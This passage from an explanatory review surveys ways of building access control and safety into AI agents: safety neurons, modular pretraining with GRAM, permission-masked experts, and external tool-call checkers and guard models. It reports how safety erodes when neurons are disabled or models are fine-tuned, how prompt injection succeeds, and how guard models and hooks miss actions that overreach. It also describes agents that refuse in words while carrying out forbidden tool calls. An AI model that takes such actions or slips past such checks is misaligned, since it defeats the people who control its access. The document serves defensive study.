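NeST did almost as well as full fine-tuning while training a tiny fraction of the parameters. On the multimodal models, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 55.3% to 1.1%. NeST's advantage over LoRA is less certain, since it shrinks from 6.5 percentage points to 0.5 with the second judge. Behrouzi and colleagues also used the smallest possible LoRA matrices (r = 1) to keep the number of trained parameters low, and larger ones might have done better.

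The models lost some general ability. Average accuracy fell from 60.9% to 57.2% on MMLU, a test of academic subjects, and from 74.0% to 69.1% on a set of science questions. The models refused only 0.9% of harmless prompts, but this was an easy test because the prompts came from the same collection of reasoning questions as the harmless training examples. A doctor's question about a lethal dose would be a harder test. The probe's harmless prompts also came from this collection, so some of the selected neurons may respond to the difference between reasoning questions and other requests rather than to harm.

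### Does it matter which neurons are trained?

A comparison with random neurons would show how much NeST's selection contributes. The main ablations vary the selection threshold and the number of groups, but don't include this comparison. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (Shi, Shen and colleagues, 2026) includes it for a related method. That method ranks neurons by their average activity on harmful requests, multiplied by the strength of their outgoing weights. It selects the top 3% in each layer, excluding any that also rank in the top 3% for harmless requests.

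They first disabled the chosen neurons in Qwen3-VL, a model that reads both text and images, and tested it in ten languages. The table shows the average rate of successful attacks when the harm came mainly from the image or mainly from the text.

| Qwen3-VL | Harm in the image | Harm in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 30.7% | 19.6% |
| Random neurons disabled | 26.1% | 20.7% |
| Safety neurons disabled | 51.2% | 58.4% |
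| Random neurons trained | 7.7% | 7.3% |
| Safety neurons trained | 6.2% | 5.5% |

Disabling the chosen neurons did far more damage than disabling random ones, but hardly affected scores on mathematics and image understanding. *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) reports the same contrast between chosen and random neurons in text-only models.

The choice of neurons seems to matter less in training. Shi and colleagues found that training random neurons achieved 94% of the improvement from training safety neurons for harm in images and 87% for harm in text, although they call the safety neurons "irreplaceable targets". A model may need particular neurons to refuse, yet learn to refuse better through almost any small part of its layers. If that's generally true, most of the benefit of methods like NeST comes from training a few parameters on good examples, and finding the right neurons adds a little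 more. NeuronTune provides some evidence that selecting the right neurons matters more than this. When Pan and colleagues removed the selection step, refusals of harmful questions fell to 8.5%, below the unmodified model's rate. But NeuronTune only rescales neurons, whereas Shi and colleagues change their incoming weights, which gives training more freedom to create a new response.

### Damage and repair

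If safety depends on a few neurons, a developer can improve it with little effort, but damage to those neurons can also remove it. In the experiments in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026), disabling safety neurons raised the attack success rate to at least 85% in three of four ordinary models, with less than an 8% drop in accuracy on harmless tasks. A model could therefore lose most of its protection and still seem to work normally. In models the researchers had trained to withstand such damage, disabling safety neurons reduced safety much less and hurt ordinary performance more.

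NeST's threat model excludes anyone who can make such changes. Behrouzi and colleagues assume that the provider hosts the model and that attackers can only send prompts and read the answers. An attacker may know that the provider uses NeST, but has no access to the weights, the neurons' activity or the training process. Behrouzi and colleagues say that someone with unrestricted access could attack the model directly, whatever the training method. These assumptions fit Bob, who only talks to the agent, but not an employee who can copy or edit the model file. The tests also don't cover hostile instructions in documents that an agent retrieves.

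A company can also remove a model's safety by accident when it trains the model further for its own purposes. Behrouzi and colleagues examined ten public variants of the text models in their study, fine-tuned by other developers for tasks such as medicine, finance and programming. Attacks on the variants succeeded 53.8% of the time on average, up from 44.5% for the original models. The rate for one small model rose from 25.7% to 58.0% after training on Chinese reasoning and science questions, though a Russian-language variant of another model became somewhat safer.

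To repair the variants, the researchers reused the list of neurons and groups from each original model and trained new shared changes. This reduced successful attacks to 0.8% on average and at most 1.6% for any variant. This is a strong result for maintenance because the company doesn't have to repeat the search for each variant. But the test measured only safety, so it doesn't show whether the medical model remained as good at medicine.

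Freezing the safety neurons during later training might prevent the loss, which would be better than repairing it. However, *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024) found that freezing worked only when the new training set had ten examples and more than half of the safety neurons were frozen. It may fail in other cases because training creates new routes around the frozen neurons. Other studies have reported that freezing does preserve safety, so it remains unclear how well the method works.

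Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, tried instead to filter out the harmful part of an update. They fine-tuned models on a mix of mathematics problems and harmful examples, then removed the part of the weight change that lay along the main directions of the earlier safety training. This made the models less harmful but also worse at mathematics. In their experiments, those directions strengthened whatever the model was learning, useful or harmful.

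A company that built permissions into neurons might face the same problem, even if it later fine-tuned its agent only on product manuals unrelated to access.

### Do different searches find the same neurons?

In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) tested whether several methods each find the same parts of a model when the harmful examples change. One method scores each neuron by how much the model's internal state changes without it. The researchers ran this method on ten sets of harmful questions. In four models, the neurons found every time made up 48% to 62% of those found at least once. After the researchers removed neurons that also matter for harmless questions, the share fell to between 14% and 19%.

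NeST seems far more stable. The neurons it found overlapped by 77% on average when the researchers changed the probe's random starting point, and by 90% when they changed the harmful dataset. Part of the difference comes from the number of sets compared. Suppose every search finds the same 80 neurons plus 20 that no other search finds. Two searches then find 120 different neurons and share 80 of them, or 67%, while ten searches find 280 and share the same 80, or 29%. The methods also differ, and Li, Su and colleagues didn't test NeST.

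A stable result can still be wrong if the search selects the same irrelevant neurons each time. *Tripwire* (2026) makes this objection to probe-based searches, arguing that some of the selected neurons may only correlate with the safety judgement and that nothing limits the share of false selections.

The number of safety neurons also varies widely between studies. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) reports 48 to 130 per model for text, while Chen and colleagues report 20,000. Disabling this smaller group reduced refusals on a new set of harmful questions by only 2 to 21%. The same search found at most nine safety neurons for images in any of the ten models. These results make it hard to regard safety neurons as a fixed component that an engineer could locate, label and inspect.

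### Refusing in words but not in actions

The main tests of NeST, NeuronTune and the multilingual method measure what a model writes, but an agent also takes actions, and a refusal in words doesn't always prevent them. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six models and found that each sometimes refused a harmful request in text while carrying it out through a tool call. This happened 219 times even when the system prompt stressed safety.

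*Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) looks for an internal cause. In four of five models, the signal associated with refusing in conversation was weaker when the model was choosing an action. An agent might therefore tell Bob it can't share the client list and still email it to him. Restoring the signal corrected only a minority of the unsafe tool calls in four of the models, mostly by making the model abandon the call rather than choose a safe one.

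Training on written refusals doesn't reliably solve this. In a small experiment in *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), such training reduced harmful tool calls in some models without affecting harmless calls. But two models stopped using the tool even for harmless requests, and another began repeating fragments of tool calls. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) searches for neurons involved in tool calls, but it studies invalid, unnecessary and missing calls, not unauthorised ones.

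### Harmful requests and forbidden requests

The main limitation of safety neurons for access control is that they respond to the content of a request rather than to who is making it. A request to summarise the quarterly report is harmless whether it comes from Alice or Bob. NeST's probe learns from prompts labelled harmful or harmless, so its training doesn't favour neurons that respond to the user's role.

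Behrouzi and colleagues suggest that NeST could target other behaviours if developers changed the search, but they test only safety. A search for permission neurons would need examples that repeat the same request under different roles, each labelled permitted or forbidden. It might still fail for the same reason as in the biology and chemistry example, where a linear probe could read the label and the subject but not whether they matched. The probe would need neurons that respond to a combination of role and request, such as a junior analyst asking for client names. A feed-forward neuron can do this, but none of these studies looks for one that does.

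*SECNEURON* (2025) comes closest to connecting neurons with permissions. The developer identifies neurons that matter for one task but not for others, and encrypts the model before distributing it. Each organisation that runs a copy can decrypt only the parts its permissions cover. This controls which tasks a copy can perform, but Alice and Bob have the same access when they use the same copy.

Zhang and colleagues, who developed AAAC, consider it impractical to isolate neurons for permissions. They argue that a model's knowledge is spread across the network and mixed with its general abilities, so separating the knowledge that belongs to one permission would damage the rest. They give this as a reason for steering hidden states but don't test it on neurons. The overlap between safety and helpfulness supports their argument, as do the results of Ponkshe and colleagues.

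But their argument is stronger against storing restricted knowledge in a few neurons than against using a few neurons to trigger a refusal. Shi and colleagues could disable refusals with little effect on other abilities, which suggests that the decision to refuse is easier to isolate than the knowledge behind an answer. Neurons that only trigger refusals would leave the client names in the weights or the retrieved documents, so the model could still reveal them whenever those neurons failed to activate.

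## Can a restricted ability be kept in a part that is switched off?

The position paper's "dedicated neurons" could also mean that a developer trains the restricted knowledge into a separate part of the model and switches that part off for users without permission.

Such a design can offer two guarantees. The first is that the model lacks the ability when the part is off, so no prompt can bring it out. The second is only that the part did not run while the model handled an unauthorised request. The second can hold without the first, because the rest of the model may have learned the same material.

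### One adapter for each permission

The simplest removable part is a LoRA addition, or adapter, like those Permissioned LLMs trains for each domain of a company's data. *AdapterSwap* (Fleshman, Khan and colleagues, 2024) adds a way to choose among the adapters a user may use. In its example, a cardiologist and a hospital finance employee both ask what the average cardiac visit costs. Software ranks the adapters by relevance to the question and skips those the user has no permission for. The cardiologist's answer can draw on patient records, while the finance employee gets an answer based on payroll and supply costs.

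Fleshman and colleagues tested four models of about 7 billion parameters on pages from 21 websites, with one adapter per website. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. When the software could use any adapter, perplexity was between 1.9 and 4.2. When it could not use the adapter for a page's own website, perplexity rose to between 15 and 68. The software applied the next most relevant adapter instead, so some of the increase may come from an unsuitable adapter rather than from missing knowledge.

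The ranking picked the right adapter only 69 to 81% of the time, so users didn't always benefit from the adapters they were permitted to use. Averaging the three most relevant adapters gave worse results, and in one model raised perplexity from 3.1 to 1,456. Permissioned LLMs reports similar problems for users with access to several domains.

*Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (Shaaban and Elmahallawy, 2026) gives each adapter a different policy, such as revealing personal data or masking it. A small trained network selects the adapter based on a secret key token at the start of the prompt, and it always selected the right one in the paper's tests. If someone steals the key, the company can replace it without retraining the model or the adapters, which was not possible with SudoLM's key. Until the company replaces it, the thief can see everything the key unlocks. If the login system selected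 the adapter directly, the company would not need a key in the prompt, which can be stolen, or a trained network, which has to be tested.

An adapter can't withhold what the original model learned from ordinary web pages. To withhold that, a developer has to intervene during pretraining, when the model first learns from a huge collection of text.

### Leaving the material out

The direct method is data filtering, where the developer removes the restricted documents before pretraining. A model can't repeat a document it wasn't trained on, and an attacker can't easily restore the missing ability with a little fine-tuning. Researchers therefore judge other ways of removing an ability against filtered models.

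Filtering has two drawbacks for access control. Each set of permissions needs its own model, so five sets require five training runs. Filtering also needs accurate labels. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) mentions a classifier for hazardous biology that found 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Using it meant discarding more than 8% of the training data.

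*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposes keeping the restricted documents in the training data but confining what the model learns from them to a chosen region of the network. The method does this by masking gradients, the values used to update each weight during training. The developer can later delete the region, which removes most of the restricted ability.

Shilov and colleagues refined the method and used it to isolate biology in a model of 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. After they deleted the biology region, the model needed fine-tuning on 92 million tokens of biology to match an ordinary model's performance, the same amount as a model trained on strictly filtered data. A model treated with unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge after training, needed only 13 million. The method made training on general knowledge roughly 6% less efficient.

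### How GRAM trains its modules

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extend this idea to several abilities that a developer can switch separately. Their method is called GRAM, for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. It adds a small module for each restricted subject beside the feed-forward part of every layer. The output is

$$h_{out} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h_{in})$$

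Here h_in is the hidden state that enters the feed-forward part. E₁ is the ordinary feed-forward part, called the core, and E₂ to E_N are the added modules. Each switch m_i is 1 or 0, and the core's switch is always 1.

Suppose the core produces (2, 1), the virology module (0.5, −1) and the cybersecurity module (3, 3). A user with permission only for virology gets (2, 1) + (0.5, −1) = (2.5, 0), and the cybersecurity module contributes nothing, however the user phrases the request.

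During training, the label on each batch of text determines which parts run and which parts learn:

- For a batch on a restricted subject, the core and that subject's module both run. The module always learns from the batch. The core and the other shared weights learn from it with probability p_as.
- For a batch of general text, the core always runs and learns. With probability p_cr, a randomly chosen module also runs and learns, so that the core works whether or not a module is on.

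A third setting, p_af, controls how often text on each restricted subject appears in training.

In the main experiment, p_as was 0.5 and p_cr was 0.2, so the shared weights learned from about half of the virology batches. Anthropic's summary of the work, *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, describes a stricter version in which only the module learns from virology text. Roland and colleagues allow some learning in the shared weights because it makes the model better at the permitted subjects, though the model also keeps more of the restricted ability when a module is off.

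### What a compute ratio measures

To measure how much of an ability remains, Roland and colleagues compare each model with a baseline, an ordinary model trained on all the data. Their measure is the compute ratio:

$$CR(M, D) = \frac{L_D^{-1}\big(\ell(M, D)\big)}{L_D^{-1}\big(\ell(M_{BL}, D)\big)}$$

The loss ℓ(M, D) is model M's error in predicting text on subject D, and M_BL is the baseline. The function L_D⁻¹ converts a loss into the number of training steps the baseline took to reach it.

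For example, suppose the baseline trains for 10,000 steps and ends with a loss of 2.5 on virology papers. With its virology module off, a GRAM model has a loss of 2.7, which the baseline reached after 6,000 steps, so the compute ratio is 6,000/10,000 = 0.6. Ideally, the ratio is near 1 for permitted subjects and low for removed subjects.

In the example, a ratio of 0.6 corresponds to a loss only 8% higher than the baseline's, because most of the improvement in prediction comes early in training, so it doesn't mean that 40% of the ability is gone. Even a model that has never seen a virology paper will score well above zero, since general text teaches it grammar and much of the vocabulary. The ratio measures how close a model comes to a filtered one, but not whether it could help someone carry out a dangerous experiment.

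A small experiment by Roland and colleagues shows the typical pattern. They trained 26-million-parameter models on children's stories covering 48 labelled topics, four of which could be removed. They then tried to restore the removed topics by fine-tuning on a few examples. The table gives average compute ratios.

| Method | General stories | Permitted topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
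|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Unlearning (MaxEnt) | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM nearly matched filtering, using one training run instead of five. LoRA removed the topics more thoroughly but was worse at general stories. MaxEnt trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about the restricted text. It mostly hid the knowledge, and fine-tuning brought nearly all of it back.

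In one sample, a boy wakes to a whirring sound outside his home. With the module for alien encounters on, the model continued the story with a small glowing alien in the yard. With the module off, it wrote about tiny robots working in the fields. This second version still made sense, but the model used something from its general knowledge in place of the alien.

On the same stories, isolating a subject also weakened the model on permitted topics. When the shared weights learned nothing from the restricted topics (p_as = 0), the ratio was 0.69 for removed topics and 0.88 for permitted ones. When they learned from every batch (p_as = 1), it was 0.89 and 1.04. A company can have stricter separation if it accepts a somewhat weaker model for the people who have permission.

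### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

In the main experiment, Roland and colleagues trained models of 800 million parameters on about 16 billion tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens on each of four restricted subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp. Lisp, a rarely used programming language, stood in for a company's private code. The general data included ordinary scientific papers so that a model couldn't seem to know virology merely because it knew how papers are laid out.

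GRAM roughly matched data filtering on general text, on the permitted subjects and on the removed ones. It also resisted fine-tuning about as well as data filtering did when the attacker had around half a million tokens on the removed subject. MaxEnt again lost most of its effect. GRAM's results partly answer the objection that Zhang and colleagues, the developers of AAAC, raised to isolating permissions. Separation seems feasible for broad subjects if the model's developer plans for it from the start of training.

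LoRA did about as well as GRAM in this experiment. Each restricted subject had its own adapter, added to a base model trained only on general text, so the base model could not have memorised any restricted papers. A company that can train its own filtered base model may therefore not need GRAM. Roland and colleagues note that the small amount of restricted data favoured LoRA, whose low-rank matrices might lack the capacity for much more.

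The two methods differed when a user had several permissions. With all four modules on, GRAM predicted virology papers as well as it did with the virology module alone. With all four LoRA adapters on, performance fell on every subject. Turning GRAM's four modules on or off gives 2⁴ = 16 sets of permissions from one training run, whereas Permissioned LLMs worked best with a separate addition for each combination. The comparison covers only virology alone and all four subjects together, so the results for combinations of two or three subjects are less certain.

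### Half of the labels missing

GRAM's clearest advantage appeared when Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half of the training data, in a test of models with 400 million parameters. The filtered model and the LoRA base model were trained on unlabelled text as if it were general text, so they learned from unlabelled virology papers. GRAM kept all its modules on for unlabelled text and trained every part on it. With the modules then switched off, GRAM's compute ratio on the restricted subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA (lower is better). GRAM was slightly worse on general text, at 0.96 against 0.99.

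The likely explanation is what Cloud and colleagues call absorption. The virology module first learns features from labelled virology papers that help predict such papers. It can then correctly predict much of an unlabelled one, which leaves less error for the core to learn from. More of the new knowledge therefore goes to the module, although no label directs it there. Roland and colleagues haven't tested this explanation directly.

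Some real situations would be harder for GRAM than this test. The missing labels were spread at random, whereas a company might have no labels at all for one department's files. A virology paper wrongly labelled as general text is also worse than an unlabelled one, because GRAM would not make sure that the virology module was on for it. Roland and colleagues list such non-random errors as an open question. The test also didn't include a stricter form of filtering, in which a very cautious developer could discard all unlabelled text but would lose half of the general data too.

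### Larger models

Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, keeping virology on and the other three subjects off. GRAM and LoRA performed much like the filtered models at every size. Larger models fell further behind their own baselines on the removed subjects, while their general performance stayed close to baseline. Larger models may depend more on specialised text to improve, so they lose more when it is missing.

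The trend is relative, and in absolute terms the larger models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones. So a company that must keep an ability below a fixed level of danger can't conclude that a larger model with its module off is safer than a smaller one.

Anthropic also reports that restoring a removed ability became relatively harder and more expensive as models grew. Part of this comes from the test's design, which gave every model the same half a million tokens for fine-tuning on each removed subject. That was about 22% of the smallest model's original training text on the subject, but only 0.2% of the largest model's. A determined attacker would collect more text for a larger model. The two largest sizes also had only one run each, and a change in the training procedure made GRAM's score on virology unexpectedly high at 5 billion parameters.

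The knowledge needed to make a vaccine overlaps with the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon, and there may be no way to remove one without damaging the other, whatever the model's size. Roland and colleagues tested models that only predict text, before the instruction tuning that turns such a model into an assistant. This tuning could strengthen or weaken the separation. They also haven't tried GRAM on models as large as the leading ones, and Anthropic says that it hasn't used the method in any of its production models and may never do so.

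### Choosing experts by permission

Many large language models run only some of their parts for each token. In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer can have many feed-forward parts, called experts, instead of one. A small router scores each expert for the current token, and only the k experts with the highest scores run. The layer combines their outputs. Training adjusts the router to choose experts that improve the model's predictions, without regard to which users may use them.

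Huang and Singh (2026), in *Policy-Masked Private Experts*, put an access decision ahead of the router's choice. They freeze an existing mixture-of-experts model, add a pool of private experts to some layers and train only the new part. At those layers, the software adds a mask m_e to the router's score z_e for each expert e:

$$\text{experts that run} = \text{top-}k\,(z_e + m_e), \qquad m_e = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the user's pool contains } e \\ -\infty & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

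Suppose k = 2, public experts A and B score 1.2 and 0.4, and private experts C and D score 3.0 and 2.5. Without the mask, C and D would run. For a user without permission, the mask adds −∞ to the scores of C and D, so A and B run instead. A prompt might raise C's score to 100, but the mask would still exclude it. For an authorised user, the mask hides the public experts at these layers, so only private ones run.

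The permission comes from trusted metadata, not from the prompt. The software allows access to the private experts only if a field named allow_private has the logical value true. If the field is missing or misspelt, or contains the word "true" as text, the software denies access. If Bob, the junior analyst, has no permission, he still gets an answer from the public experts.

The software also has to keep requests separate. A model usually stores intermediate results in a cache to avoid repeating calculations, and results from Alice's authorised request could carry information from the private experts into Bob's request. Huang and Singh therefore tag each cache with its permission and reject any attempt to reuse it under a different one.

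### Zero private experts in 96 denials

Huang and Singh tested the system on Qwen3-30B-A3B, adding 32 private experts across two layers. They devised 64 attack scenarios, in which users claimed higher roles, metadata was missing or malformed, authorised and unauthorised requests shared a batch, or a request tried to reuse a cache. The scenarios produced 152 access decisions, 96 of them denials. According to the route logs, which record the experts chosen for each token, no private expert ran in any of the 96. Separate counters attached to the experts matched the logs. The logs give auditors a more direct record than a model's refusals do.

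A model that had only learned to refuse could refuse correctly 96 times and still have a failure rate of about 3%. Here the prompt cannot change the mask, so the tests mainly check whether the surrounding software works as intended. The protection still fails if someone compromises the login system, the code that sets the mask or the server that runs the model.

Huang and Singh also put a LoRA adapter with almost the same number of trained parameters behind a switch meant to disable it for unauthorised requests. Across 200 benchmark tasks, parts of the adapter still ran 1,225 times when access was denied, about 0.04% as often as when it was allowed. The 96 denials come from a different test, but the private experts didn't run when access was denied on the 200 tasks either.

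This is a warning about that particular switch, but it doesn't prove that LoRA is unsuitable for access control. Huang and Singh added the switch after the main experiment and don't say why the calls occurred. A server that never loaded the adapter for an unauthorised request couldn't run it by mistake. The result does show why a developer should check which parts ran, since the switch appeared to work when judged only by whether restoring access restored the same answers.

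### Unused, but not absent

The private experts learned from 8,524 examples of tool use. The table shows how often the model succeeded with the original public experts alone and with the private ones.

| Test | Tasks | Public experts | Private experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks similar to the training data | 100 | 56.0% | 61.0% |
| New benchmark | 75 | 50.7% | 72.0% |
| Sealed benchmark | 160 | 15.0% | 14.4% |

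The gains were 5.0 and 21.3 percentage points on the first two tests, but the first gain rests on only five tasks. The difference was close to zero on the third test, which Huang and Singh opened only once, after finalizing their methods. The matched LoRA adapter scored 55% on the first test and 70.7% on the second, so private experts were not clearly more useful on the new benchmark. In a second model, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, private experts raised the success rate on tasks similar to the training data from 9% to 36%.

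A user without permission therefore still gets a model that can use tools in about half the cases on the first two tests. Huang and Singh state that their guarantee covers only the newly trained part, because the public experts and the shared attention parts may already have similar abilities. On the sealed benchmark, the mask worked perfectly but withheld no measurable ability.

GRAM's modules don't run when they are off either, but Roland and colleagues test the stronger claim that switching them off makes the model worse at the restricted subject. They confine the subject to the modules during pretraining, whereas Huang and Singh start with a model that has already learned whatever its original training data contained. But Roland and colleagues did not test software that connects the switches to a login system. A developer could put GRAM's modules behind a mask like Huang and Singh's,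 but neither group has tried this.

The two promises differ less for company secrets. If only the private experts were trained on the files that name confidential clients, the public model's weights would not contain those names. Keeping the private experts off would then keep the names out of Bob's answers, unless the names reached the model in some other way.

### Tool calls and documents

An agent is most likely to get knowledge missing from its model from a document. When Roland and colleagues presented GRAM on the forum LessWrong, a reader asked whether the method would still be useful once models could learn missing knowledge during use or work it out themselves. The reply was that a developer can monitor the material users supply, and that having to supply it makes misuse harder. This defence is reasonable for virology, where a user would have to provide a great deal of text, but it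 helps much less with a quarterly report. If the agent retrieves the report and puts it in the prompt, the model can summarise it with every module switched off.

Neither design authorises tool calls. Changing a client's telephone number takes no specialised knowledge, so a model without its cybersecurity module can still write the tool call to do it. Huang and Singh's private experts make a model better at using tools, but the public experts can use tools too, and a denied request may still end in a call that runs with the agent's full authority. Switching on a virology module for an authorised virologist doesn't establish which patients' records that person may open. Huang and Singh therefore require separate authorisation for tools, document retrieval and any later action.

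Both designs also suit a few broad abilities better than thousands of document permissions. In the main GRAM experiment, each module had 49.2 million parameters, so a thousand modules would add about 49 billion parameters to a model of 800 million. Smaller modules would add fewer, but each would still need enough text to learn from. When Roland and colleagues divided a fixed amount of restricted text among 20 story topics instead of four, the separation held but became somewhat weaker. Huang and Singh tested a single private pool and make no claim about several levels of access at once.

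Document permissions also change often. If a company opens a finance department report to the whole staff, what the model learned from it stays in the finance module until someone retrains the model. With a conventional access list, the company would only have to change one entry.

*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) shows that a model can have many separate parts. The researchers trained a model of 1 billion parameters on about 6 million Wikipedia articles and treated each article as a separate source. Every layer had 500 neurons that were always on and a pool of 8,000 others. Each article's title determined which 100 neurons from the pool were on while the model learned from that article. When the researchers instead used the neurons assigned to the most similar other article, the model lost most facts that appeared only in the original article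 but kept those that also appeared in other articles.

The design saves space because articles share neurons. On average, each neuron in the pool serves about 75,000 articles, but two articles share only one or two of their 100 neurons. Switching between sets of neurons leaves the other articles intact. Permanently deleting an article also removes neurons that other articles use, so zeroing the neurons of 80 articles would leave a typical remaining article with only about 37 of its 100.

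Ghosal and colleagues designed their method to remove sources, not to serve users with different permissions. In their tests, they told the model which article a question came from. A company's software would have to identify the right document for each question, check that the user may see it, and switch on the corresponding neurons. Software that can do the first two steps could give the model the document instead.

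## How do checks outside the model work, and are they slower?

An external module can intercept each call before it runs, and so provide the separate authorisation that Huang and Singh require for tools and documents. How much time this adds depends mainly on what the module does with a call after intercepting it, though the position paper argues that only built-in control is fast enough for real-time use.

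### A calendar request in AC4A

*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) describes a system that compares each call with permissions a person has granted. A permission pairs a resource with an action, such as reading the calendar for June 2026. Resources form a tree, so permission for a year covers its months and days. Users grant the permissions in the prototype, but in a company a supervisor or the legal department could do so.

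Suppose that the agent may read the calendar for June 2026, and the user asks when she is free in July:

1. The agent calls the calendar tool with July's dates, and AC4A intercepts the call.
2. AC4A passes the tool's name and arguments to a permission function written by the calendar's developer. The function returns what the call needs, which is "read" for July 2026.
3. AC4A subtracts the "read" permissions that the agent holds. The June permission covers no part of July, so all of July remains.
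4. Because something remains, AC4A blocks the call and sends the agent an error message. Depending on the settings, the agent asks the user for the missing permission or suggests a way to do without it.

If the user had asked about June, nothing would have remained and the call would have gone through. In Sharma and Grossman's demonstration, AC4A also blocked an attempt to add an event on 29 June because the agent was allowed to read that date but not to create anything.

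When the agent holds several permissions for an action, AC4A subtracts them one after another. If N is what the call needs and H₁ to H_k are the permissions held, then

$$R_0 = \{N\}, \qquad R_i = \bigcup_{n \in R_{i-1}} \text{diff}(n, H_i)$$

and the call may run only if R_k is empty. Here diff(n, H) is the part of n that H does not cover. A request for 1 January to 15 February, for example, leaves 1 to 15 February after AC4A subtracts a January permission, and nothing after it subtracts a February one. No language model takes part in the subtraction, so a persuasive prompt can't change the result.

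### What the check misses

AC4A relies on the permission function to report correctly what each call touches. If the function reports that a call needs only January, but the tool also returns events from the first half of February, AC4A will let those events through. Sharma and Grossman's sample calendar function shows how easily such errors arise. It infers the action from the tool's name and treats any name without a word such as "create", "add", "update" or "edit" as reading, so a tool called "delete_event" would need only read permission.

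Even a correct function can let an agent do or learn more than intended. Permissions last until someone removes them, so an agent with permission to change one event on a given day could later delete another event on the same day. An agent that may read only this week's events can also learn something about next week from an event marked "weekly". AC4A hides the forbidden parts of a web page before the agent sees it, but anything nobody has labelled stays visible.

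The check also ends once the call has run. If AC4A lets an agent read the quarterly report for Bob, the junior analyst, it can't control whether the agent then gives him an overview or the full figures.

Some violations appear only in a sequence of calls. An agent may have permission to read the client list and to send mail, but not to mail the client list to a competitor. *AgentGuard* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) handles such cases with a central server that receives each proposed call with the user's identity, role and session history. The server's rules can allow the call, deny it, or refer it to a language model or a person. The system in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) supports rules about which earlier events an action depends on, even when those events involved a different agent.

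A rule also has no effect if calls aren't checked against it. Shaw (2026), in *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, connected one policy service to agents in four places: the agent's own code, a gateway in front of the tools, a proxy on the network, and a hook that a coding agent runs before each call. Checks in the other three places gave the same decisions as checks in the agent's own code on every case they could handle, with one exception. If an argument contained a whole number of 2⁵³ or more, the hook failed before checking the policy. With the default settings, the call still went through, so a rule limiting a search to 100 results could fail to stop a request for 10³⁰.

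### Rules written for each task

In AC4A, people choose the permissions. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) instead has a language model write a policy for each task. If a user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list in an email, the first policy allows only a search for that email. Once the agent has read the list, the model can propose allowing more tools. The new policy needs approval if a solver determines that it allows anything the old one didn't. Otherwise it takes effect at once. Ordinary software checks every tool call against the current policy and blocks any call that matches no rule.

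On AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection, Progent reduced successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. Only 6% of policy updates needed approval, and the researchers approved them all automatically, which made the test harder. But Progent is designed for cases where the user is honest and the attack comes from an email or document. If Bob asks for the client list, the model may well write a policy that lets him have it. To prevent this, the company would have to use fixed rules that the model's policy can't override, which Shi and colleagues call generic policies.

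CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2025, separates trusted and untrusted text more strictly. One model sees only the user's request and writes a program to carry it out. Another reads emails and documents but can't choose tools. An interpreter runs the program and tracks where each piece of data came from, so a hostile email can't change which tools run. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) reports that CaMeL blocked 99.3% of attacks but completed only 31.0% of legitimate tasks, while Progent blocked 88.4% and completed 93.7%. On a second benchmark, Progent's completion rate fell to 69.2%.

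### A second model as the judge

Some decisions are hard to write as rules. For example, an instruction to "clean up old branches" may or may not allow a coding agent to delete branches on a shared server, depending on what the user meant. Developers can send such cases to a guard model, a second language model that judges requests, answers or actions.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has one in its auto mode. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a call passes through up to three steps:

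- Fixed rules allow low-risk actions, such as reading files or editing them inside the project, without consulting the guard model.
- For other actions, the guard model decides with a single token whether to block.
- If it decides to block, it considers the same action again and writes out its reasoning before making the final decision.

The guard model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of the tools. This keeps out most injected instructions and prevents the agent from arguing for its own actions. When Anthropic included the omitted text, the guard model became worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. This result is evidence against the position paper's assumption that a checker with less context must be less accurate. But if the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the guard model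 can't determine whether the agent looked up the job's name or made it up.

The written reasoning reduces interruptions but lets more overreaching actions through. In a sample of 10,000 real tool calls, the one-token step alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the full process blocked 0.4%. On 52 real actions that had gone too far, the one-token step alone let 6.6% through, while the full process let 17% through.

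A guard model may still be better than asking the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers caught a dangerous command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

### Detectors that read the main model's hidden states

A third option is a probe that reads the hidden states the main model already produces. Like an external module, the probe has its own weights and can block an answer, but it also has access to the internal context that, according to the position paper, a checker should use. It needs very little extra computation because it doesn't process the conversation again.

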